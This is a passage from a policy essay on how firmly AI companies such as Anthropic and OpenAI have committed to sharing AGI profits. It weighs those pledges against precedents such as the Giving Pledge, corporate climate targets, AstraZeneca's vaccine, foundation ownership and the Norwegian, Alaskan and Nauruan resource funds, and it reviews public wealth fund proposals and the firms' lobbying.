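*Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* (Lutz, 2025) reports the Giving Pledge's complaint that the study relied on incomplete data and excluded gifts to foundations. The Pledge is wrong about the foundations, since the $164 billion consists of such gifts. But the data are incomplete, because donors don't have to disclose what they put into donor-advised funds or give through LLCs, so the true totals are probably higher.

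The pledge's defenders also say that it made large gifts normal among the very rich. Buffett called it "quite a success" in an email quoted in *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* (Shibu, 2026). Taryn Jensen, the pledge's interim leader, said that many signers had already met their commitments (Angelo, 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). Even Chuck Collins, who co-wrote the study, credited the pledge with getting billionaires to explain their giving publicly and learn from one another (*Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). This could be a real benefit, but nobody knows how much the signers would have given anyway.

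Signers can also change their minds. The investor Peter Thiel has urged about a dozen of them to withdraw. Shibu reports that the letter from Coinbase chief Brian Armstrong disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024 without a public explanation. Larry Ellison of Oracle said in 2025 that he was "amending" his commitment so he could also fund for-profit ventures.

These averages give a rough check on the pledges by Anthropic's founders. At the offering price, the founders held about $140 billion of stock and had pledged $112 billion of it. Charities would get about $60 billion if the founders gave the same average share as the signers who have died, and $25 billion if they gave the same average share as the living signers. Neither number is a forecast, because the founders have promised a larger share than the Giving Pledge requires and have only just become this rich. But counting on the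 full $112 billion means assuming that they will give a far larger share than Giving Pledge signers have on average.

#### Pledges with a recipient or a deadline

Buffett had made a firmer promise in 2006, when he wrote an "irrevocable" pledge to give stock to the Gates Foundation every year for the rest of his life. The pledge had three conditions, according to The New York Sun's *Buffett Bets on Gates*. Bill or Melinda Gates had to be alive and active in running the foundation, it had to remain a charity, and it had to spend the full value of his gifts on top of a minimum share of its other assets.

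Buffett gave the Gates Foundation $48 billion over nearly two decades. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation* that he gave it nothing in July 2026, after his relationship with Gates had deteriorated. According to Berkshire Hathaway, the company he used to run, Buffett now intends to give his remaining shares, worth about $140 billion, to four foundations linked to his family, and to do so by the end of 2034. It is unclear whether his conditions allowed him to stop giving to the Gates Foundation. The public may lose nothing, because the money should still go to charity, but the Gates Foundation has lost a large source of income. It still has any of the $48 billion it hadn't spent, because Buffett had already handed that money over.

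Jeff Bezos promised in 2020 that his Earth Fund would spend $10 billion on climate and nature by 2030. John (2026), in *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*, reports that the fund has spent about a quarter of that money with four years left. It would have to spend about five times as fast as it has so far to finish on time. The pledge isn't due yet, but anyone can tell that it is behind schedule because it has an amount and a date.

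### What companies did after signing statements

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. They promised to deliver value to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The Roundtable had said since 1997 that companies existed mainly to serve shareholders, so many people saw the new statement as a major change.

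For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) followed the 128 American public companies in the group for two years and read more than 600 of their documents. They reasoned that a company serious about a new purpose would write it into its governance guidelines, the rules that guide its directors. During those two years, 105 of the companies updated their guidelines, but only nine changed what they said about the company's purpose. Fifty-seven kept language that put shareholders first.

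Shareholders at 26 of the companies proposed steps to implement the statement, and all 26 companies opposed the proposals. Most replied that signing had not required any changes. Bebchuk and Tallarita also found no company that tied its directors' pay to the interests of workers or communities, though companies commonly paid directors in stock.

A company could treat its workers better without editing its guidelines, so this evidence is about whether the companies bound themselves. *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* examined their behaviour and reached a more favourable conclusion. Signatories were slightly more likely than other companies to leave Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They already had better ratings for how they treated employees and communities, and signing predicted high ratings later.

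Both studies can be right, because the statement may have attracted companies that were already somewhat better without changing much about how any of them behaved. The statement was also hard to break. Luca Enriques, a law professor at Oxford, called its central promise "too generic to actually benefit stakeholders" (Fortune (2021)).

Targets for cutting carbon emissions are easier to check because they have numbers and dates. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. Eighty-eight missed their targets, and another 320 had targets that disappeared. One of these was Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention its target for that year, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting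 Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

The other 633 companies, or 61%, did neither. The failure rate is therefore about 8% if every company whose target disappeared had quietly met it, and 39% if none had. The true rate is probably closer to 39%, since a company that meets its target has good reason to say so.

Lu found that journalists covered only three of the 88 failures. The stock market did not react significantly, and the companies' media sentiment and environmental scores did not change significantly. Yet announcing a target had improved both. A company could gain goodwill by making a promise and keep that goodwill after breaking the promise. In the earlier calculation of when default becomes worthwhile, these companies' loss of goodwill would be close to zero.

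### AstraZeneca's vaccine

Sharing a windfall means giving up profit when it is available, as AstraZeneca did during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 it agreed with the University of Oxford, whose scientists had designed the vaccine, to sell the vaccine without profit during the pandemic, and permanently in poorer countries. AstraZeneca and its partners supplied about 2.5 billion doses by the end of 2021, usually for a few dollars each. AstraZeneca's vaccine sales that year were about $4 billion, while Pfizer, which had made no such promise, sold about $37 billion of its vaccine.

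The weak point of AstraZeneca's no-profit pledge was the condition for ending it. The Financial Times reported in October 2020 that the company's agreement with a Brazilian manufacturer allowed AstraZeneca to treat the pandemic as over from July 2021. In November 2021 the company announced that it would start taking a modest profit on new orders because the disease was becoming endemic. The World Health Organization did not declare the global emergency over until May 2023. AstraZeneca kept the no-profit price for the poorest countries.

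Giving up profit didn't guarantee equal prices either. In early 2021, South Africa agreed to pay an Indian manufacturer $5.25 a dose, more than twice what the European Union was paying AstraZeneca.

This is still a good record. The company gave up a lot of money, and its partner, Oxford, had made access a condition of the deal. The promise also had to last only a year or two, under the same chief executive and worldwide scrutiny. But it left room for interpretation, and AstraZeneca decided for itself when the emergency was over, much as a firm might decide for itself whether it had built AGI.

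### Shares that moved to a foundation

Several American health insurers began as nonprofits and later became for-profit companies, which raised the same problem as OpenAI's conversion. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its operations into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold part of it to investors. Blue Cross argued at first that it didn't have to give its assets to charity because the nonprofit still existed. State regulators and consumer groups disagreed. The dispute ended in 1996 with about $3.2 billion going to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

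The foundations were separate from the insurer and sold their WellPoint stock over the following years, so their money no longer depended on the company's success or goodwill. Both still make grants 30 years later.

In New York, by contrast, the state legislature took 95% of the proceeds when Empire Blue Cross became a for-profit company in 2002, and left 5% for a new foundation. The state took the money largely to pay for raises for health workers, who may well have deserved them. Consumer groups sued, but the state's highest court ruled against them in 2005. The case shows that a government can redirect a charity's assets if it acts before an independent owner has them.

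A foundation can also keep the shares and enough votes to control the company, so it doesn't need to sue. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. In 2025 it used those votes to replace much of the company's board after a disagreement about how quickly the board should change.

Such arrangements seem to last. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Selection probably explains part of this, since founders are more likely to leave a foundation a solid company than a failing one.

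But foundations can be very slow to spend. In 2024, the Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded about 10 billion Danish kroner (roughly $1.4 billion). That pays for a lot of medical research, but it was only about 1% of the assets of the foundation's investment company.

### Oil money in Norway and Alaska

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and also owns large stakes in the oil fields. It made its first deposit in a national fund in 1996, and by the end of 2025 the fund held about $2 trillion, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian. Under a 2001 guideline, governments should spend only the fund's expected return, which they first estimated at 4% a year and later at 3%.

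Norway's oil fund belongs to the state, and the central bank manages it under rules that parliament can change. Governments have sometimes spent more than the guideline allows, including during the pandemic, but the main parties still support it. Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found the oil, and most countries can't copy that.

Alaska made a promise in two parts and has kept only the part in its constitution. In 1976, voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest the fund's principal but can't spend it. The other part, a yearly dividend for residents that started at $1,000 in 1982, came from an ordinary law.

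After oil prices collapsed, Alaska had a large budget deficit, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court ruled unanimously in 2017 that the formula in the dividend law did not oblige the state to pay. Since then, politicians have set the amount each year. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won after campaigning to restore the full dividend, but the legislature mostly refused to fund it. In 2025 residents received $1,000, while the old formula would have given them more than $3,500. After inflation, the 2025 payment was worth less than a third of the first dividend.

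The principal is intact, and the fund holds more than $80 billion. Alberta, the Canadian oil province, shows what might have happened without the constitutional rule. It also created a fund in 1976 and at first deposited 30% of its resource revenue. But an ordinary law set that share. The government halved the share in 1983 and stopped the regular deposits in 1987.

The Pacific island of Nauru is a less encouraging example than most of these. It put royalties from phosphate mining into a trust that was worth more than A$1 billion around 1990. Its politicians borrowed against the money and invested it badly, including in a failed London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. Nearly all of the money was gone within about 15 years.

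### Whether early transfers last longer

These cases allow a rough test of whether assets survive better when whoever made the promise hands them to an independent owner early than when they only state an intention.

| Case | Handed over early? | Independent owner? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving Pledge signers who have died | Varied | Varied | 8 of 22 gave at least half |
| Business Roundtable statement | No | No | 9 of 105 updated guidelines had new language on purpose |
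| 2020 emissions targets | No | No | 320 of 1,041 companies' targets disappeared |
| AstraZeneca's vaccine | No | No | Largely kept, but the company chose when to stop |
| California insurance foundations | Yes | Yes | Still making grants after 30 years |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Yes | Yes | Still controls the company |
| Alaska's principal | Yes | No, but the constitution protects it | Intact |
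| Alaska's dividend | No | No | Cut from 2016 |
| Norway's fund | Yes | No | Intact |
| Nauru's trust | Yes | No | Almost all lost |

The idea fits most of the table, but people who hand over their assets early may be more sincere than people who don't. If so, the transfer would be a sign of good intentions and might add little protection of its own.

Cases where the same promisor could reach some of the money but not the rest are more convincing. Alaska's politicians faced the same deficits and voters when they cut the dividend but not the principal, which was out of their reach. Buffett could fall out with Gates before or after any yearly gift, but he could redirect only the gifts he hadn't yet made.

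Norway and Nauru show that an early transfer isn't enough by itself. Both governments set money aside but kept control of it, and the outcome depended on how well they governed. An independent owner matters most when nobody can be sure that whoever made the promise will stay trustworthy, as is the case with an AI firm over several decades.

Survival is also a low standard. A foundation that preserves its assets forever and spends 1% a year would count as a success in the table, even though it might do little for someone who has just lost a job to AI. A transfer also needs a payout rule, and Alaska's experience suggests that this rule should have the same legal protection as the principal.

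By these standards, Anthropic's fund is more like Norway's or Nauru's than California's, because Anthropic has set the shares aside but still owns the fund. The OpenAI Foundation is closer to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, except that most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

### What carries over to AGI

The ways these promises failed should carry over fairly well to AI, because none depends on a particular technology. They include vague wording, a trigger that the promisor controls, a payment base that shrinks before anyone calculates the payment, and a weak penalty for breaking a promise that few people are watching.

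The percentages are less reliable. Most companies may have met their 2020 emissions targets, but many of those targets were modest and therefore cheap to meet. A firm that owes $200 billion a year has a much stronger reason to try to avoid paying, so a base rate from small promises is probably too optimistic. The California foundations' $3.2 billion was a record at the time, but it is about 2% of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. Publicity might make large promises more likely to be honored, because a company that kept a trillion dollars it had promised to the public would get the press coverage that nearly all of the missed emissions targets escaped.

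AGI could also leave much less time to build institutions. Norway found its first major oil field in 1969 and made the first deposit in its fund in 1996, so it had 27 years to argue about taxes, set up a state oil company and learn from its mistakes. Even the California insurance dispute took about three years, in a business that was changing slowly. If an AI firm's profits grew tenfold in three years, outsiders would have to negotiate any unfinished arrangement with a far richer opponent.

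Norway also had a much stronger position than a government might have against a firm with AGI. The oil lay under Norway's seabed, and companies needed its permission to drill. They could threaten to leave but couldn't take the oil with them, while an AI firm's models are much easier to move.

Alaskans could vote out politicians who cut their dividend, and they still lost most of it. The benefits of AGI are supposed to reach people all over the world, few of whom can vote in California, Delaware or US national elections. Politicians there would find it easier to redirect money meant for Kenyans than money meant for their own voters.

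The timing of Alaska's cut is also a warning, because the state took the money when its other revenue collapsed. If AI replaced many workers, governments that rely on taxing wages would also run short, just when those workers most needed a payment. Those governments might then take the public's share to fund schools and hospitals. Proposals for a public AI wealth fund have to deal with this risk, because a government may still be able to take money from an owner that is independent of the firm.

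## Weighing the promise against firmer arrangements

A firm that wants to share its gains can choose how hard it will be to back out later. The table lists the options from most to least dependent on the firm's continued goodwill. The costs are for an imaginary firm worth $1 trillion.

| Arrangement | Cost to the firm now | Who could undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Nothing | The firm | Nobody can prove that the firm broke it |
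| Revocable pledge of 20% of the shares | Almost nothing | Whoever made it | It is most tempting to abandon when it is worth most |
| Signed Windfall Clause | Little, unless investors expect a windfall | The firm and the distributor together | The firm can keep its reported profits low |
| 5% of the shares, given irrevocably to an independent body | $50 billion | Rarely anyone except a court or legislature | The body may spend slowly or badly |
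| 5% public stake held by government | $50 billion | A later government | Politicians may divert the money |
| Tax | Little until the firm makes a profit | A later legislature | Firms can lobby against it, and people abroad may get nothing |

A pledge has an amount, so people can at least tell when the promisor gives less. But the amount can overstate what the pledge is worth. If a 20% pledge has a one-in-five chance of still being in force when the money arrives, its expected value is 4%, and the public would do better with an irrevocable gift of 5%.

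Under a Windfall Clause, the distributor could sue the firm if it didn't pay. But the two could agree to change the contract, and a distributor that feared losing in court might accept less.

Once a firm has given shares to an independent foundation, it no longer has to decide whether to be generous. But it can still lower the shares' value by issuing new stock cheaply to insiders or selling its best business to a company its executives own. Other minority shareholders face the same risk and can sue over it, so it helps if the foundation holds the same class of shares as investors with good lawyers.

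The United States already taxes company profits at 21%, so the American public has a claim on AI profits that doesn't depend on a firm's promise or consent. Of every $100 in taxable profit, shareholders keep $79, and a 5% stake would entitle the government to $3.95 of that. Congress could raise about as much by increasing the tax rate from 21% to 25%. But a government with shares could sell some before the company made a profit, whereas a company with large losses may pay little income tax for years. The government would also keep its shares if the company moved abroad.

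Governments can undo both arrangements. Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017, Alaska's politicians cut the oil dividend, and Nauru's politicians lost nearly all of their country's fund. A government that owns shares also has a reason to protect the company's profits. If it held a 5% stake, a safety rule that cut the company's value by $100 billion would cost the government $5 billion on paper. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. This conflict can be managed, as in Norway, which owns most of its largest oil company and still taxes the industry heavily, but Norway is unusually well governed.

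### Giving people income or capital

Governments could share the money in several ways. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sorted the main proposals by how much control ordinary people would have over capital, meaning the companies and machines that would produce most income if few people earned wages. From least control to most, they are:

- Philanthropy: the owners give away what they choose.
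- Universal basic income: the state pays everyone cash.
- A sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares and distributes the dividends.
- Universal basic capital: each citizen owns shares, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- Universal basic capital with kill switches: citizens can also physically shut down some of the equipment they own.

The last proposal, a kill switch, is deliberately extreme. Workers can strike today, which gives governments and employers a reason to keep them reasonably happy. If robots did all the work, people living on a basic income would have no labor to withhold, and the state might eventually stop paying them. A kill switch would restore something like the power to strike, but it would risk letting people destroy important infrastructure.

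Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, because every rich country already supports many people whose labour it doesn't value highly, especially the elderly. They also give reasons why the state shouldn't simply pay cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Some people would save too little, and a few very rich owners could become a danger to everyone else. A large public fund might also invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

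Their order differs from the one in the table above. A basic income paid from taxes needs no goodwill from AI firms, but it ranks low for control because its recipients depend on the state. The choice between a tax and a block of shares therefore depends partly on whether someone distrusts future governments more than future companies. Philanthropy ranks badly in both. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it, yet the founders' pledges and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are both philanthropy.

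### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas, including a Public Wealth Fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the main passage. The fund would give "every citizen" a stake in growth from AI, including people with no investments. It would buy long-term assets in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI did not specify who would pay into the fund, and left governments and AI companies to agree on where the first money should come from.

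OpenAI itself promised much less. On the web page for its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it offered research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for its models, and a workshop in Washington to discuss the ideas. It committed no money or stock to the fund. Altman called the paper a starting point rather than a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

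The idea became more specific in July, when OpenAI suggested that leading American developers each hand over 5% of their equity. The shares would go into a government fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Quartz (2026), and the plan might need an act of Congress.

The Fulcrum estimated that the fund would hold about $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta all joined OpenAI in giving 5%. OpenAI would then contribute only about a twentieth of the total. Every company would give up the same fraction of itself, so the split is fair in that sense, but it helps explain why the others are less enthusiastic. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each American would receive about $94. The fund would have to be more than ten times larger to pay each American the $1,000 that Alaskans received in 2025.

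The gift would also cost the OpenAI Foundation money. If OpenAI gave the government 5% of the company by issuing new shares, every existing owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth, and the Foundation's roughly $190 billion stake would lose about $9.5 billion. The Foundation, a charity whose mission is to benefit all of humanity, would pay for more than a fifth of a gift to Americans unless the other shareholders agreed to cover its part.

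### Proposals from Anthropic and from Washington

Anthropic stayed out of the plan for companies to donate shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Four months later, it set aside the same percentage, 5%, in a fund that it owns.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a public policy framework with three levels of response. At about 5% unemployment, the government would extend the investment accounts it already opens for American children to all working-age adults, and could fund them partly with shares in AI companies. At about 10%, the government would extend unemployment insurance, and Anthropic would support rules to limit how quickly firms replace workers, if the rules applied to every firm.

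The third level covers unemployment above historical peaks, when the government might need new taxes and a basic income or sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic listed possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and the use of AI, but was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". A levy on Anthropic's revenue would cost the company money, whereas customers would pay most of a general consumption tax. The company said it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but did not say what that share should be.

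The third trigger is also vague. The historical peak in unemployment could mean the 14.8% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933. People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so AI could replace many workers without the rate reaching either figure. Anthropic suggests that governments also watch labour's share of national income, which would be a better trigger for sharing profits because it falls when income moves from workers to owners.

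Senator Bernie Sanders's much larger proposal, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would impose a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock, according to R&D World. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would be worth about $1.2 trillion at OpenAI's June valuation and Anthropic's offering price. Between its stake and the existing corporate tax, the government would be entitled to about 60% of the companies' profits, less than the 78% that Norway charges oil companies. But an AI company can move more easily than an oil field, and the companies would probably go to court to challenge a tax aimed at so few of them.

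Writers at LPE Project, a website about law and political economy, said the bill put their own idea into practice. They warned that if Congress did nothing, the companies and the administration might make corrupt private deals instead. A law would at least publicly set the same terms for every company.

The Trump administration hadn't settled on a design in June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into the children's accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he didn't expect AI companies to pay normal dividends "for a very long time". A public fund, like Anthropic's, would therefore have to sell shares to make payouts.

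### Bostrom's open global investment model

Most of these proposals would pay only Americans. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggested letting people and institutions worldwide buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Shareholders could include private investors, pension funds, charities and foreign governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The companies could reserve shares with many more votes for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. The host government would still regulate safety but promise not to seize the companies or single them out for punitive taxes. The companies could also spread their data centres across several countries to make seizure harder.

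Bostrom thinks that existing property rights may be more reliable than a new institution designed in a hurry. A foreign power that owned part of the leading developer would also have less reason to race against it. Since investors can already buy shares in several AI companies, the model requires fewer changes than an international project would. Anthropic's stock market listing moved it closer to this model, although its founders kept most of the general vote.

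Bostrom compares his model with an AGI project owned by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared the gains equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that global share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, so his model would be slightly less unequal.

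That is a low bar, since a poor farmer in Malawi gets nothing from either arrangement. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. But somebody who buys Anthropic stock at a valuation of $1.5 trillion has already paid for the success that investors expect, and gains only if the company does even better. Open investment would give more people a chance to profit from AGI, but mainly those who already have savings.

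The model also conflicts with some of the firmer arrangements. A government that had promised not to single out AI companies for punitive taxes could hardly take half of their stock. One way to combine the two is to give shares to an independent global fund before making that promise. Bostrom hopes that nonprofits with a duty to all of humanity will own a significant part of the company.

### Whether firms support laws that would bind them

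One AI lobbyist told Semafor that no AI company would make a real effort to give the government a stake, even those that had spoken in favour of it. Outsiders can test this by checking whether a firm supports a particular bill that goes against its own interests, and whether its political spending supports the same cause.

Outsiders should consider a firm's positions on safety laws separately from its positions on laws about money, because a firm can want both strict testing and low taxes. Lobbying records are of limited use because American disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but don't require it to state which side it took.

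#### OpenAI

OpenAI lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, and he vetoed it. Tech Policy Press pointed out that the bill would have required audits and incident reports, both of which OpenAI recommended in an April 2026 paper. OpenAI may have objected to a state making these rules instead of Congress, though by June 2026 it supported three state measures on AI safety in its policy agenda (OpenAI 2026): California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also wanted a federal law that would override state rules on the same risks. Such a law would help the public only if its rules were at least as strong as the state rules it replaced.

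That same month, the political group Leading the Future was trying to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York. Bores lost. The group favours lighter regulation and has received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). An unofficial tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $25 million from Brockman.

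OpenAI and its president, Brockman, can act separately, so the company could support the final RAISE Act, which was weaker than the bill the legislature had passed, while he opposed Bores. But Brockman helps run the company, and he has put far more money behind lighter regulation than OpenAI has publicly offered for work on its own policy ideas. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which makes its spending harder to follow.

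OpenAI's record on taxes is also mixed. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. In its April paper, the company suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or on "sustained AI-driven returns", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A company can consistently want cheaper investment now and higher taxes on profits later, but only the tax credit request was specific enough for Congress to act on. OpenAI's June agenda mentions tax and public wealth funds only in passing.

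Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the April paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune (2026). He thought the AI industry should instead put its political money and lobbying skills behind such proposals. Whether a company does so is a good test of its promises, and OpenAI hasn't passed it yet.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic does better on safety laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the company had helped pass the same three state measures. He now wants outside testing to be mandatory and the government to be able to block dangerous models. The company's political spending matches this, including the $40 million it gave Public First Action. According to a report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, an earlier $20 million was only for educating the public about AI policy.

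A rich company can afford testing rules more easily than a new competitor can, but Anthropic is still taking a risk, because a power to block models could stop its own releases.

Anthropic's support for sharing money is much less specific. Amodei suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could pay for a basic income, and wrote that the company intended to give its safety proposal and its jobs framework "substantial financial backing". So far, its best-known political spending has been on safety. Neither company has run a prominent campaign for a tax on itself at a stated rate.

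#### The other developers

Executives at Meta and Microsoft have been cool towards public stakes, according to Semafor. Meta has put $65 million into two political committees of its own, one of them for California, although the tracker lists both as dormant. In 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta has made no large promise to share its profits, so its lobbying doesn't contradict one.

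Google and Microsoft have also promised too little for outsiders to find much of a mismatch between their promises and their actions. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, has endorsed a universal basic income and backed SB 1047 in 2024. But he spent more than $250 million on that year's elections, mostly to elect Donald Trump, who did not campaign for a basic income.

Political spending is evidence of what donors want, even when their candidates lose. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that cryptocurrency and AI groups spent $250 million and that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

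### How OpenAI and Anthropic could make their promises firmer

Anthropic's most useful change would be to give the Public Benefit Fund's shares irrevocably to an independent charity whose directors it doesn't choose. Attorneys general could then act if the charity misused the shares. If Anthropic already intends to give them away, it would lose only the ability to change its mind. Until it makes that transfer, it could amend its charter at no cost so that nobody can take shares back from the fund without the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent.

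The fund also needs a payout rule. If it had to give away 5% of its shares each year from 2028, it would give away about 42 million in the first year. Anthropic could also require its board to add 2% after each price milestone, instead of letting it choose whether to add up to 2%.

The founders could move their pledged shares into irrevocable charitable trusts as their lockup ends. Over five years, each founder would transfer about 38 million shares a year. They would still control the company through their special voting share. A founder who wants more time to choose causes could sign a binding pledge with a default charity and a final date, so someone could sue if the money never came.

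OpenAI has already given its Foundation real stock, so the Foundation's independence matters more. If outsiders replaced four of the nine directors who also sit on the company's board, the Foundation would have an independent majority. The Foundation could also promise to spend its $25 billion over five years. That would be $5 billion a year, five times what it approved in 2026 but less than 3% of its stake.

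OpenAI could publish the size of the Foundation's warrant and replace the single tenfold threshold with smaller steps. It could also give the Foundation a larger share of extreme payouts, which would restore some of what the public lost when OpenAI removed the profit cap. For example, the Foundation might keep its 22% of the first $3 trillion that OpenAI pays its owners and receive half of everything above that. If payouts totaled $10 trillion, the Foundation would get about $4.2 trillion instead of $2.2 trillion. Microsoft and the other investors would have to agree, and they would want something in return.

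If OpenAI is serious about the 5% public stake, it could put the shares in an independent trust now, without waiting for its rivals. The trust would give them to a public fund if Congress creates one by 2030, and otherwise to charities that work worldwide. The other shareholders could cover the Foundation's part of the cost.

Both companies could also publish a Windfall Clause they would sign if their main competitors did, and name a tax rate on AI profits they would support. Anthropic has said it will put substantial money behind its jobs framework, so outsiders can check how much of that money goes towards passing a tax that Anthropic would have to pay.
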